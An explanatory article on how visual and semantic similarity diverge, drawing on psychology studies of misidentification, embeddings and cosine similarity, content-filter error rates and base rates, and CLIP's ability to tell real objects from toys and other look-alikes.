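# How visual similarity leads to misidentification of objects in images and to evasion of content filters

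## What does it mean for two things to look alike?

Stage blood looks like blood but contains none. Lyric Opera's *A Bloody Good Recipe* (2019) lists the ingredients used in the company's production of Strauss's *Elektra*: seven gallons of glycerin, one gallon of distilled water, corn syrup, chocolate syrup, coffee creamer, cornstarch, and red and blue food colouring. Most of these are common kitchen ingredients, and the mixture resembles blood only in appearance. McGill University's *A Bloody Mess* points out that syrup-based blood works well in films but can't be used for transfusions.

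Visual similarity is how alike two things look, whatever they are. Semantic similarity is how close two words or descriptions are in meaning. Where the two differ, people and machines can misidentify an object or action in an image, meaning they assign it to the wrong category. They are often misled by a look-alike, which resembles the members of a category without belonging to it, as a toy gun does. The difference also matters for content filters, the automatic checks that online services use to block requests and pictures that break their rules. Some of these filters examine words and some examine pictures, and a word only indirectly indicates how a picture will look.

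Two things can be similar in looks, in meaning, in both or in neither. In *A stimulus set of words and pictures*, De Groot, Koelewijn and colleagues (2016) assembled examples of three of these combinations for psychology experiments. They paired each of 100 words with four pictures: one similar to the word only in meaning, one similar only in looks, and two similar in neither. For "banana", the pictures show a monkey (meaning), a canoe (looks), and a tambourine and a hat (neither). The set doesn't include pairs that are similar in both, though these are common among the things in a kitchen cupboard.

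| | Close in meaning | Distant in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Look alike** | a cup and a mug | a banana and a canoe |
| **Look different** | a banana and a monkey | a banana and a tambourine |

Volunteers then rated every pairing from 0 to 10. One group judged how much the two objects "looked alike" and another how much they "had to do with each other". De Groot and colleagues use these questions as their definitions of visual and semantic similarity. Among English speakers, the visual matches, like the canoe, averaged 4.86 for looks and 0.92 for meaning. The semantic matches, like the monkey, averaged 1.02 for looks and 5.93 for meaning, and the unrelated pictures stayed below 0.5 on both scales. So people can judge looks and meaning separately, though not perfectly, since pictures that only looked like the named object still scored higher on meaning than unrelated pictures did (0.92 against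 0.37). De Groot and colleagues suspect that a clean separation is impossible, because knowing what a cat is includes knowing what it looks like. Some of their pairs are less innocent than the banana and the canoe, such as "drill" and its visual match, a gun.

Since they picked pairs in which looks and meaning diverge, we cannot tell from their set how often the two diverge in general. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, compared every pair of categories in CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They used five measures of similarity in meaning, based on WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy of "is a" relations (an orchid is a flower). The simplest counts the steps *d* between two concepts and scores their similarity as 1/(1 + *d*), so identical concepts score 1 and concepts three steps apart score 0.25. They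 also used five measures of visual similarity, most of which compare the photographs of one category with those of the other. They averaged each group of five and compared how the two averages rank the pairs. The rank correlation was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 unrelated ones. Knowing only whether two categories are the same or different already gives 0.17. Meaning therefore predicts looks, but only weakly, at least for these categories and measures.

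An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look little alike. Among categories that look alike but are distant in meaning, the sharpest disagreements all involved "forest", paired with animals that people tend to photograph among trees. Brust and Denzler attribute this partly to the labels, because "deer" and "forest" are distant in meaning as nouns, but a full description of the deer photograph would mention the trees.

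Some researchers reserve the term semantic similarity for closeness in a hierarchy of categories, where a monkey and a banana are far apart. They call the looser link between the two semantic relatedness. In its broad sense, semantic similarity includes both closeness in the hierarchy and relatedness. A content filter has to account for both, since a rule against violence covers injuries as well as weapons, which are related but not close in the hierarchy.

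### Alike in what respect?

In Brust and Denzler's study, the five measures of visual similarity barely agreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.89 for the five measures of semantic similarity. The semantic figure is somewhat inflated because all five measures use the same WordNet hierarchy. Even so, the low visual figure fits an old complaint that the phrase "looks like" leaves out the respect in which two things are alike.

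Fake blood has to match real blood in at least two properties, which Scientific American's *Fake Blood Made Scientific* gives as colour and viscosity (resistance to flow). Blood is about four times as viscous as water, and corn syrup is more than a thousand times as viscous as blood, so undiluted corn syrup runs too slowly even when it is the right shade of red. Chocolate syrup is the wrong colour, so it can pass for blood in a black-and-white picture but not in a colour one.

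Two images can be alike in many ways, including colour, shape, texture, pose, lighting and background. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a cow statue beside four candidate images, each of which resembles it in a different way. It is not obvious which candidate is most similar overall, but it is clear which is most similar in colour, pose or background.

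To measure how similarity depends on the aspect being compared, researchers generated sets of three images and asked people to pick the odd one out, both overall and for one named aspect at a time. They designed each set so that the odd one out would change with the aspect. In three pictures of a dog in a park, for example, one might differ in the dog's pose, another in the lighting and the third in the colour of the trees. They collected more than a million judgments on about 24,000 sets. Two people judging the same set on the same aspect agreed 67.5% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing, so people can disagree even when told which aspect to compare.

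DreamSim, an earlier measure that gives a single overall similarity score, matched a randomly chosen person's answer 50.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also tested existing vision-language models, which relate images to text, for instance by answering questions about a picture. The best of these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 58.4% of the time. The team then trained a vision-language model, TPIPS, on the human judgments. It takes two images and a short text prompt naming an aspect, and scores how similar the images are in that aspect. Its rate of agreement with people came within 2.8 percentage points of the rate at which people agreed with each other.

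In one demonstration, TPIPS compares each frame of a synthetic video to the first as the camera circles a teacup. With the prompt "overall", the score changes with the camera angle and a period of sunshine. With "number of cups", it barely changes, and with "cup handle position", it changes a lot as the handle passes from the right side to the left. The prompt doesn't completely exclude other attributes, however. When it named the number of objects, a pair of ducks still scored closer to other pairs of ducks than to pairs of other objects.

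"Look-alike" is therefore a relative term. A toy gun may match a real one in outline but differ in colour and surface. Whether a viewer or model mistakes it for a real gun depends on which of these features they rely on and which the picture shows.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Software compares pictures by comparing numbers. A digital image is a grid of pixels, usually with three values each, for red, green and blue. An image-recognition model passes these values through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to combine the previous layer's numbers into a new set. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) uses the values at one of the last layers as a description of the image. In VGG, one of the networks studied, that layer produces 4,096 numbers. Such a list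 is called an embedding, and training tends to place the embeddings of similar items close together.

Text goes through similar steps. The model splits the text into words or parts of words and looks up a list of numbers for each piece. It then combines the lists over several layers, so that each piece's list reflects the neighbouring pieces, and ends with one list for the whole text. Some vision-language models place images and texts in the same space. CLIP, a widely used one, has two encoders, the parts that produce embeddings, with one for images and one for text. Training moved each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. Software can then measure how well a sentence fits a picture by comparing their embeddings.

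The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and runs from −1 to 1. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both lists, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three entries, that a photograph of a banana has the embedding *a* = (2, 1, 2) and a photograph of a canoe has *b* = (1, 2, 2). Then

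$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}=\frac{2\cdot 1+1\cdot 2+2\cdot 2}{\sqrt{4+1+4}\;\sqrt{1+4+4}}=\frac{8}{3\cdot 3}\approx 0.89$$

The two lists point in nearly the same direction. If a tambourine had the embedding (−2, 2, 1), multiplying its entries by the banana's and adding the products would give −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the similarity would be 0. Doubling every entry in an embedding changes its length but not its direction, so the similarity stays the same.

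The same formula can measure similarity in looks or in meaning, depending on what the numbers describe. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) applies it to object categories, each reduced to 200 numbers from the output of an image-recognition network. By that measure a football helmet is close to a soccer ball, though the two are far apart in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The nearest neighbours by looks and by meaning are similar for "Egyptian cat" but very different for "mushroom" and "red wine". *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) includes a comparison that uses only the category names. It puts each name into the phrase "a photo of a …", runs the phrase through CLIP's text encoder and compares the results by cosine. Even these distances probably don't measure meaning alone, because CLIP learned its words from captioned pictures.

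Peterson and colleagues tested how well similarity scores computed from networks' embeddings match human judgments. They collected ten similarity ratings for every pair of photographs within each of six sets of 120, and compared them with scores from a measure closely related to cosine similarity. VGG's embeddings accounted for 58% of the variation in the ratings for animals but only 19% for furniture. When the researchers gave each entry in the embedding its own weight, chosen to match human ratings, the figures rose to 74% and 35% on images that had not been used to choose the weights. These networks date from the mid-2010s, so we can infer little about current models from the exact values. The reweighting is of more lasting interest because it amounts to choosing which respects count, much as a text prompt does in Wang and colleagues' measure.

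### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Similarity comes in degrees, but a filter must either allow an item or flag it, so it needs a cut-off. Any cut-off produces both false positives, which are harmless items that the filter flags, and false negatives, which are harmful items that it allows. A stricter cut-off reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Look-alikes worsen this trade-off because many of them fall close to the cut-off.

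What counts as an error also depends on the rule. Flagging a photograph of an actor covered in stage blood is a false positive if the platform forbids images of real injuries, but correct if it forbids gore of any kind. If the picture is generated, there was never any blood, real or fake, so a rule about such pictures has to be about what they appear to show.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of checked items that are actually of the kind sought. For example, a filter might catch 90% of harmful pictures and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are harmful, a base rate of 1%, the filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 15% of its 585 flags are right. If 1,000 of the 10,000 are harmful, the same filter catches 900 and wrongly flags 450, so two thirds of its flags are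 right. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the base rate at which it was measured. For rare things, such as a gun in a school corridor, most alarms can be false even when the detector is good.

### Where the filters sit

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A service built around such a model can use a text filter, an image filter, or both. The text filter checks only the words of the prompt, before the model generates a picture, so it can refuse a request without using computing time on the picture. It may be a list of forbidden terms or a model that measures how close the prompt is in meaning to forbidden descriptions. The image filter checks the picture itself before the service displays it. It may be a classifier trained on labelled pictures, or it may compare the picture's embedding with the embeddings of forbidden categories.

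The two filters examine different things, and a prompt does not determine everything in the resulting picture. When Wang and colleagues prepared their image sets, a language model wrote the prompts and listed the aspects in which the pictures were supposed to differ. But the pictures sometimes departed from the prompts or varied in ways that no prompt had mentioned, such as pose or object size, so the researchers had to use a vision-language model to check the finished images and correct the lists.

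Pictures uploaded to a social platform are already finished, whether they come from a camera, an editing program or a text-to-image model elsewhere. A text filter on the platform checks the caption, hashtags and comments, and perhaps lettering that software has extracted from the image. If a picture has no text in it or with it, the text filter has nothing to check. The image filter checks the picture itself, at upload or later. Platforms can also use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from a picture's appearance, which is nearly the same for nearly identical pictures. A platform can compare the hash of a new upload with the hashes of pictures that moderators have already removed, and so find copies even after slight changes in size or compression. This method does not recognise a new photograph of the same kind of scene.

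Human reviewers usually handle some of what the filters flag, along with reports from users. With a real photograph, they may have to decide whether a red liquid is blood or something else. That question never arises with a generated picture, which shows no actual liquid. If the pixels aren't enough to tell, the caption can be the best evidence.

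## When do people mistake an object for one that looks like it?

People can notice that two objects look alike without mistaking one for the other. Someone who sees a banana clearly won't take it for a canoe, even though volunteers in a study by De Groot and colleagues rated the visual similarity of such pairs at nearly 5 out of 10. Whether people make a mistake depends on how close the resemblance is, how well they can see, and which other answers they are considering. Psychologists have one formula that converts the distance between two things into a similarity, and another that converts similarities into error rates.

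### From resemblance to error rates

The American psychologist Roger Shepard set out the first formula in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987). He treated things as points in a space where the distance *d* between two points stands for how different they seem to an observer. Similarity *s* then falls exponentially with distance:

$$s = e^{-d}$$

Similarity is 1 at distance 0, and each unit of distance multiplies it by about 0.37. It therefore drops mostly at short distances, and moving things that are already far apart even further away reduces their similarity only slightly.

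Shepard could not measure such distances directly, so he inferred them from how often people or animals responded to one thing as they had learned to respond to another, assuming only that this happens less often as distance grows. He found the exponential curve in data on colours, shapes and sounds, and in pigeons as well as people. He also offered a reason for it. Suppose an animal has eaten one berry safely and does not know how wide the range of safe berries is. A berry that looks almost the same falls inside nearly every range the animal might consider, while a very different berry falls inside only the widest ones. Averaging over the possible ranges gives a curve close to the exponential.

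The second formula is a choice rule, usually credited to the psychologist Duncan Luce. It says that people give each possible answer in proportion to its similarity to what they see. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity between the item *i* and the category *j*, then

$$P(\text{answer } j \mid \text{item } i)=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_k s_{ik}}$$

where the sum runs over all the answers available. Suppose a viewer glimpses a ship and must answer "ship", "aeroplane" or "car", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that these lie at distances 0, 1 and 3. The similarities are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, which add up to 1.42. Dividing each by that total gives about 71% correct answers, 26% "aeroplane" and 4% "car" (the shares exceed 100% only through rounding).

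A short glimpse or poor light makes all objects harder to tell apart. Modellers represent this by shrinking the distances between them by the same factor. The last column shows the effect of halving these distances.

| Answer | Distance | Similarity | Share of answers | Share if all distances halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 0 | 1.00 | 71% | 55% |
| aeroplane | 1 | 0.37 | 26% | 33% |
| car | 3 | 0.05 | 4% | 12% |

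Error rates also depend on which answers are available. Without "aeroplane" as an option, the same viewer at the original distances would be right 95% of the time, even though the ship looks the same. People may also favour one answer from the start, for example because of what someone has just told them. The usual way to account for this preference is to multiply each similarity by a weight. Doubling the weight of "aeroplane" raises its share of answers from 26% to 41%.

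### Does similarity run both ways?

Shepard's formula makes similarity symmetrical, because the distance from a ship to an aeroplane equals the distance from an aeroplane to a ship. Amos Tversky objected in *Features of Similarity* (1977) that people's judgments of similarity often aren't symmetrical. In his best-known example, people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

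Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead of distances. In his model the similarity of *a* to *b* rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has:

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two lists of features, *f* measures how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights. When people ask how similar *a* is to *b*, they tend to focus on *a*, so *a*'s distinctive features count for more than *b*'s (α is larger than β). Suppose a toy gun shares six features with a real one, has one of its own (an orange tip) and lacks three that the real gun has. If every feature counts as 1 and the weights are θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the toy to the gun is 6 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 4.6, which is higher than the similarity of the gun to the toy, 6 − 2.4 − 0.2 = 3.4.

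This is a serious objection to treating similarity as pure distance, but a difference in error rates between the two directions doesn't prove it right. The choice rule can produce such a difference from symmetrical distances, because its denominator varies from item to item. If aeroplanes lie at distance 1 from ships and 2 from cars, a viewer who sees an aeroplane answers "ship" about 24% of the time, slightly less than the 26% for the opposite mistake. Unequal weights on the answers can produce a much larger gap. To tell which account is right for a given pair of look-alikes, researchers would have to count the errors in each direction and measure people's preference for one answer over the other.

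### Ships and aeroplanes

Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition*, gave people a task much like the worked example, but with five possible answers instead of three. They rendered pictures from 3D computer models of aeroplanes, animals, cars, motorcycles and ships. They varied the objects' size, position and rotation in seven steps, from no variation to a great deal, and placed the objects on plain grey backgrounds or on randomly chosen photographs.

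Twenty-six volunteers took part, with 16 for each type of background. Each picture stayed on the screen for 25 milliseconds. The screen then went blank for another 25 milliseconds before showing a patch of visual noise, which is supposed to stop the brain from processing the picture further. The volunteer then pressed one of five keys.

People did very well under these conditions, and most of their errors were confusions between ships and aeroplanes. Kheradpisheh and colleagues say this is probably because the two have similar shapes, with long bodies and sails or wings attached, though they did not measure the similarity. Closeness in meaning is a poor alternative explanation, because cars and motorcycles are at least as close in meaning as ships and aeroplanes, and people confused them much less often. The objects appeared on random backgrounds or none, so people could not use the sea or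 the sky to tell them apart. Most real photographs contain such clues, so the confusion is probably rarer outside the laboratory.

The researchers gave pictures from the same collection to eight deep neural networks of the time, which had already been trained on large sets of photographs. They fed each network's output to a simple classifier, which learned the five categories from 300 examples of each. On the hardest pictures with photographic backgrounds, two of the eight-layer networks did about as well as people, and a 19-layer network did better. A classifier that used the pixel values directly fell to chance.

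But the networks tended to make different mistakes. Three of them erred mostly on cars and motorcycles, and three others mostly on animals and aeroplanes. So a person and a network can be equally accurate without confusing the same look-alikes. People also differ from one another, though, and on a map of everyone's error patterns, three of the networks were so close to the human volunteers that it was difficult to tell them apart.

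### Two strangers who look like one person

Unlike the ship study, *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022) measured resemblance as well as errors. In one experiment, 95 students looked at 40 pairs of photographs of strangers' faces. Half the pairs showed one person twice, and half showed two different people. The students first decided for every pair whether it showed the same person, then went through the pairs again and rated how similar the two faces were, from 1 to 7.

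When students mistook photographs of two different people for the same person, they gave the pair an average similarity rating of 4.71, compared with 3.47 when they correctly rejected the match. For photographs of one person, the average was 5.48 when students accepted the match and 4.30 when they wrongly rejected it. Two photographs of one person could therefore seem less alike than photographs of two different people, and in those cases students tended to rely on the resemblance and answer incorrectly.

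The figures of 4.71 and 3.47 come from the same 20 pairs of photographs, split by whether the student had been right, so they reflect how alike the same faces seemed to different students. The students rated the faces after deciding, and those who had answered "same person" may have given high ratings to be consistent. That can't be the whole explanation, because even among students who had correctly answered "different", the pairs with higher ratings were the ones that fooled more of the other students. The correlation between a pair's rated similarity and the share of students who judged it correctly was −0.82.

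Some kinds of resemblance misled people more than others. In another experiment, 50 students also rated the similarity of the face outline, eyes, nose and mouth separately. For pairs of different people, lower accuracy was most strongly linked to similar eyes (a correlation of −0.76 between similarity and accuracy), followed by similar mouths (−0.59) and noses (−0.56). Similarity of the outline was not reliably linked to accuracy. With only 20 such pairs, this order may not hold elsewhere. Pairs wrongly accepted as the same person also tended to get high similarity ratings on all the features, whereas the ratings for correctly rejected pairs varied more between features, so a viewer could find at least one that didn't match.

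Students who were good at accepting true matches were, if anything, slightly worse at rejecting false ones. We would expect this if everyone judged by similarity but some people required more of it before saying "same". A filter's cut-off involves the same trade-off. Fysh and Bindemann suspect that people also combine the evidence from separate features differently when accepting a pair than when rejecting one.

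### Mistakes from memory, and the problem of separating looks from meaning

In a face-matching test, people see both pictures at once. More often, people compare what they see with something they remember, which can lead to false recognition, or judging a new item to be one they saw before. Researchers have used false recognition to study whether similar appearance or similar meaning causes the confusion, and the answer depends on how well they can separate the two.

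Pidgeon and Morcom (2014), in *Age-related increases in false recognition*, showed younger and older adults 240 drawings. Half were of familiar things, such as ducks and hats, and half were abstract coloured shapes that fell into groups by appearance. Ten minutes later, the participants took a surprise test with some of the original drawings, some new ones from the same groups and some unrelated ones. In the second of two experiments, they could answer "old", "similar" or "new". Younger adults called 12% of the new ducks, hats and so on "old", against 2% of unrelated objects, while older adults did so for 25% and 3%. Both groups made fewer of these mistakes with the abstract shapes. Younger adults called 6% of the new shapes from the same groups "old", against 4% of unrelated shapes, and older adults 12% against 5%.

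A new drawing of a duck looks like the old one and also shows the same kind of thing. To separate these two kinds of similarity, Pidgeon and Morcom had other volunteers rate each group of drawings. Some rated how alike the drawings looked. Others rated how close they were in meaning, judging how many kinds of thing a group of familiar objects contained or, for the shapes, how easily one name would fit them all.

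For familiar things, the study largely failed to separate similarity in appearance from similarity in meaning. Ratings of the two correlated at 0.69, so they shared about half their variation. False recognition was most frequent in the groups that looked most alike and in those closest in meaning, but these were largely the same groups. The ratings were better separated for the abstract shapes, where the correlation was 0.32 and not statistically significant, though with only 24 groups the study could easily have missed a real connection. Neither rating predicted which shapes people would falsely recognise.

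Firmer evidence for the effect of visual similarity is that false recognition increased with the number of shapes people had studied from a group. In the first experiment, older adults who had studied one shape almost never made a confident false recognition of another from its group, once the researchers subtracted the rate for unrelated shapes. After they had studied nine shapes from the group, the rate was 16%. For younger adults, it rose to 5%. The shapes in a group had little shared meaning that could explain the increase, since on average fewer than a quarter of raters gave a group the same name.

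Boutet, Dawod and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Similarity Can Drive Age-Related Elevation of False Recognition*, measured similarity by comparing the grey levels of two images pixel by pixel instead of using ratings. By this measure, their photographs of faces were about as similar to one another as those of chairs were, while those of houses varied more. They then tested the memory of 34 younger and 34 older adults for faces, upside-down faces, chairs and houses.

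People with poorer eyesight made more false recognitions of upright faces, upside-down faces and chairs (correlations of −0.32 to −0.38), but not of houses (0.02). This fits the idea that people need fine visual detail to tell similar items apart. Pixel similarity alone did not determine the number of errors. Upside-down faces led to more false recognitions than upright ones, even though turning a set of faces over leaves the similarity between their pixels unchanged. People's long practice with upright faces may explain the difference. Response speed may also explain part of it, because the four kinds of picture no longer differed reliably once the researchers took response times into account.

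Boutet and colleagues did not measure meaning, but inferred from their results that people had remembered the houses partly by what they meant. They acknowledge that other explanations are possible. Neither study therefore shows how much false recognition is due to appearance and how much to meaning. The results with abstract shapes suggest that similar appearance can cause false recognition with little help from meaning, but everyday objects that look alike usually have similar meanings too.

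### The cow-shaped mug

A cow-shaped mug looks like an animal but belongs with the crockery. To separate appearance from category, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, assembled nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and an object made to look like the animal. One set had a cow, a mug and a cow mug, and another had a butterfly, an earring and a butterfly-shaped earring. How the 27 pictures sort by appearance is almost unrelated to how they sort into living and non-living things, with a correlation of 0.07. For Pidgeon and Morcom's familiar objects, the correlation between appearance and meaning was 0.69.

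When people arranged pictures on a screen by similarity, defined however they chose, they grouped them mainly by what the objects were. Their arrangements correlated at 0.66 with the division into living and non-living things and at 0.41 with the division by appearance. They noticed that one mug looked like a cow but placed it nearer to the other non-living objects.

Their brains, however, responded differently when the researchers scanned 17 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The researchers left out the data of one person who had moved too much. In a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects, the pattern of activity for the look-alikes was closer to the pattern for animals than to that for ordinary objects. This was true even while people were judging whether the picture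 showed a living animal, which required them to group the cow mug with the mug. In the front part of the region, the response to a look-alike matched its own animal better than other animals, but the researchers found no reliable sign that it matched its own kind of object better than other objects.

Two image-recognition networks that Bracci and colleagues tested did not show this bias towards appearance and grouped the cow mug with the objects. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues later produced the human bias in networks, but only by training them explicitly on lookalike objects of this kind (*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, 2024).

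A scan of this kind averages over several seconds, so it can't show whether the animal-like response comes first or builds up. For *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) showed the same pictures to 30 people and recorded electrical signals from the scalp, which change within milliseconds. They trained software to identify from these signals which kind of picture a person was viewing. About 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the software could distinguish look-alikes from ordinary objects nearly as well as it could distinguish real animals from ordinary objects. It was much worse at distinguishing look-alikes from animals until roughly 270 milliseconds. Signals that reflected what the look-alikes really were came later and were weaker.

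Even so, people rarely made mistakes when asked whether a picture showed a living animal. They were right in 93.4% of their recorded answers for look-alikes, compared with 97.1% for ordinary objects. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because each picture stayed up for half a second and the equipment didn't record answers given during that time.

### Faces in objects

Many people have seen a face in an electrical socket or the front of a car, an experience called face pareidolia. In *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020) collected 32 photographs of objects in which people see a face and paired each with a photograph of a similar object in which they don't. They also included 32 photographs of human faces. People rated how easily they could see a face in each photograph on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating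 was 6.27 for the face-like objects, 0.70 for the similar objects and 9.96 for the human faces.

The researchers then followed the brain's response in 22 people with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields of active brain cells. About 160 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the response to the face-like objects had become less like the response to their partners and more like the response to human faces. By 260 milliseconds this shift had reversed, and brain activity grouped the face-like objects with ordinary ones. The speed of the first response suggests that people do not see such faces by slowly reinterpreting the picture. Wardle and colleagues think that the brain has a fast face detector with loose criteria, which rarely misses a face but produces false alarms that later processing corrects.

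The cow mug has a stronger effect than the face-like objects. Chen and colleagues point out that even the early response to a face-like object was more like the response to an object than to a face, whereas the early response to a cow mug was closer to the response to an animal. "Correction" is perhaps too strong a word for what happens with the faces, because people go on seeing the face in the socket long after the first quarter of a second, even though they know it is a socket.

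Whether people see a face in an object depends heavily on how its parts are arranged. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* used upside-down versions of face-like pictures as a comparison, because inverting such a picture keeps all its content but makes the face very hard to see. A measure that ignores position, such as the overall mix of colours, would rate both versions as equally face-like.

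If people respond to an object's appearance first and recognise what it is a tenth of a second or more later, they should mistake look-alikes more often when they see them only briefly or have to answer early. Kheradpisheh and colleagues interrupted their volunteers' viewing with visual noise 50 milliseconds after each picture appeared, but they used ordinary ships and aeroplanes. In the studies of cow mugs and face-like objects, people could look for at least a fifth of a second without interruption. Interrupting people's view of a cow mug with visual noise would show how often they call it a cow after only a first glimpse.

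## When do image-recognition models mistake a look-alike for the real thing?

People rarely mistake a cow-shaped mug for an animal, even though their brains at first respond to it much as they do to a cow. Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, tested whether CLIP, a model that represents pictures and sentences in one space, can also tell a thing from its look-alike. They collected about 1,200 pictures in 16 categories, including alligators, spiders, cars and houses, and named the collection RoLA ("Real or Lookalike"). About 500 show the real thing. The other 700 or so show toys, sculptures, drawings and accidental resemblances of the kind that makes people see faces in sockets. The researchers varied colour, material, lighting and viewpoint so a model could not, for example, pick out the alligator statues by colour alone.

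### Choosing between "real" and "look-alike"

Because CLIP does not answer questions in words, Cohen and colleagues had it choose between two sentences, such as "A photo of a real alligator" and "An image of an object that looks like an alligator". Its answer was the sentence whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the picture's embedding.

With the best pair of sentences, CLIP was right for 81% of the pictures. Always answering "look-alike" would have scored about 58%, the share of look-alikes in the collection. Changing the wording lowered accuracy considerably, to 74% when the second sentence was "An artificial alligator" and to 61% with "alligator pareidolia", barely better than always answering "look-alike".

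These errors could arise in two ways. The picture's embedding may not record the difference between a real alligator and a toy one, or it may record it in a form that the sentences fail to pick out. To find out which, the researchers looked for the difference in the picture embeddings alone. For each category *k*, they averaged the embeddings of the look-alikes, averaged the embeddings of the real things, and subtracted one from the other:

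$$d_k=\bar e_{\text{look-alike},k}-\bar e_{\text{real},k}$$

The result is a list of numbers giving the direction from "real" to "look-alike". The researchers then averaged these lists over all the categories except the one being tested, so the direction for alligators comes only from the other 15 categories. If it still separates real alligators from toy ones, the step from real to look-alike must be partly the same for alligators as for cats and cars.

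The researchers classified a picture by computing the cosine similarity between its embedding and this direction. If the similarity reached a cut-off, they called the picture a look-alike. Suppose, using invented embeddings with only two entries, that the difference is (1, 2) for cats and (2, 1) for cars, so the average is (1.5, 1.5). A toy alligator with the embedding (1, 3) has a similarity of 0.89 to that direction, and a real alligator with the embedding (3, −2) has a similarity of 0.20. The study's best cut-off, 0.22, would classify both correctly.

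The direction alone classified 88% of the RoLA pictures correctly, compared with 81% for the best sentences. So CLIP's picture embeddings contained more information about which objects were real than the sentences captured.

Combining the two worked better still. The researchers replaced each sentence's embedding *p* with a blend of the sentence and the direction,

$$\tilde p=(1-\alpha)\,p\pm\alpha\,d$$

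adding the direction to the "look-alike" sentence and subtracting it from the "real" one. The step size α sets how much of the blend comes from the direction. With α at 0.12, the pair containing "pareidolia" improved from 61% to 94%. A single blended sentence with a cut-off did about as well, at roughly 95%, when three quarters of the blend came from the direction.

| Method | Pictures classified correctly |
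|---|---|
| Always answering "look-alike" | 58% |
| Best single sentence | 69% |
| Best pair of sentences | 81% |
| Direction alone | 88% |
| Best pair of sentences, blended with the direction | 94% |
| Best single sentence, blended with the direction | about 95% |

Cohen and colleagues tried several cut-offs and step sizes and reported the best results, so the figures would probably be somewhat lower on new pictures. The difference between 94% and 95% is about a dozen pictures and means little.

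They also used the direction to search Conceptual 12M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, and paid people to judge the five best matches for each search. When the search used the phrase "a photo of a real", 66% of the matches showed the real thing, and using the direction raised this to 83%. With "an image of", the share rose from 24% to 83%, but the 24% doesn't measure how often the search was wrong, since a drawing of an alligator is also an image of an alligator. Searches for look-alikes remained harder, and with the direction, the best of them returned look-alikes 72% of the time.

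In another demonstration, they added the direction to a picture's embedding before passing it to a captioning program. For one picture of a spider, the original caption was about a spider's web. Adding the direction changed it to "Handmade sculpture of a spider", and subtracting the direction changed it to "A close-up of a jumping spider". Since both captions came from the same picture, this confirms what the direction represents, but it doesn't show that the program got better at telling which spiders are real.

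RoLA has only about 44 look-alikes per category, and none of its categories is a weapon or an injury. Drawings and plush toys also differ from real animals in obvious ways, such as line and material. The direction may partly reflect those differences, and it might do less well with objects that pass for something else at a quick glance, like those in *PVFH-Bench* (2026). The researchers used one early version of CLIP, from 2021, so the 81% is weak evidence of how often current models go wrong. The more useful finding is that a model's image embedding can contain a distinction that a plain sentence does not pick out.

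### Similar pictures with different captions

One reason for such failures may be that images that look alike don't always have similar descriptions. Brust and Denzler compared categories and found only a weak link between visual similarity and similarity in meaning. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found a similar gap between individual scenes. They took photographs from COCO, a collection in which each picture has several captions written by people, and embedded the photographs with one model and the captions with another. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the similarity between their captions was only 0.44. One set of captions described red double-decker buses, and the other described an old building with a spire at night. Two photographs of small birds on branches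 showed the opposite pattern, with a similarity of 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the photographs.

Gaps this large are uncommon, with the two similarities differing by more than 0.4 in about 2% of pairs. But the typical gap between an image model and a text model was about 0.17, compared with 0.05 between two text models. CLIP's image and text encoders agreed only slightly more than the separate models did, even though their training was meant to align them.

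Many vision-language models connect a picture model to a language model through a small adapter, which converts picture embeddings into a form the language model can use. The adapter is often a linear map, which means that each number it produces is a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. A linear map preserves sums, so if the picture embedding for "zebra" equals the one for "horse" plus the one for "stripes", the converted embeddings must add up in the same way. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can match every picture concept to its word only if all such relations among the pictures also hold among the words.

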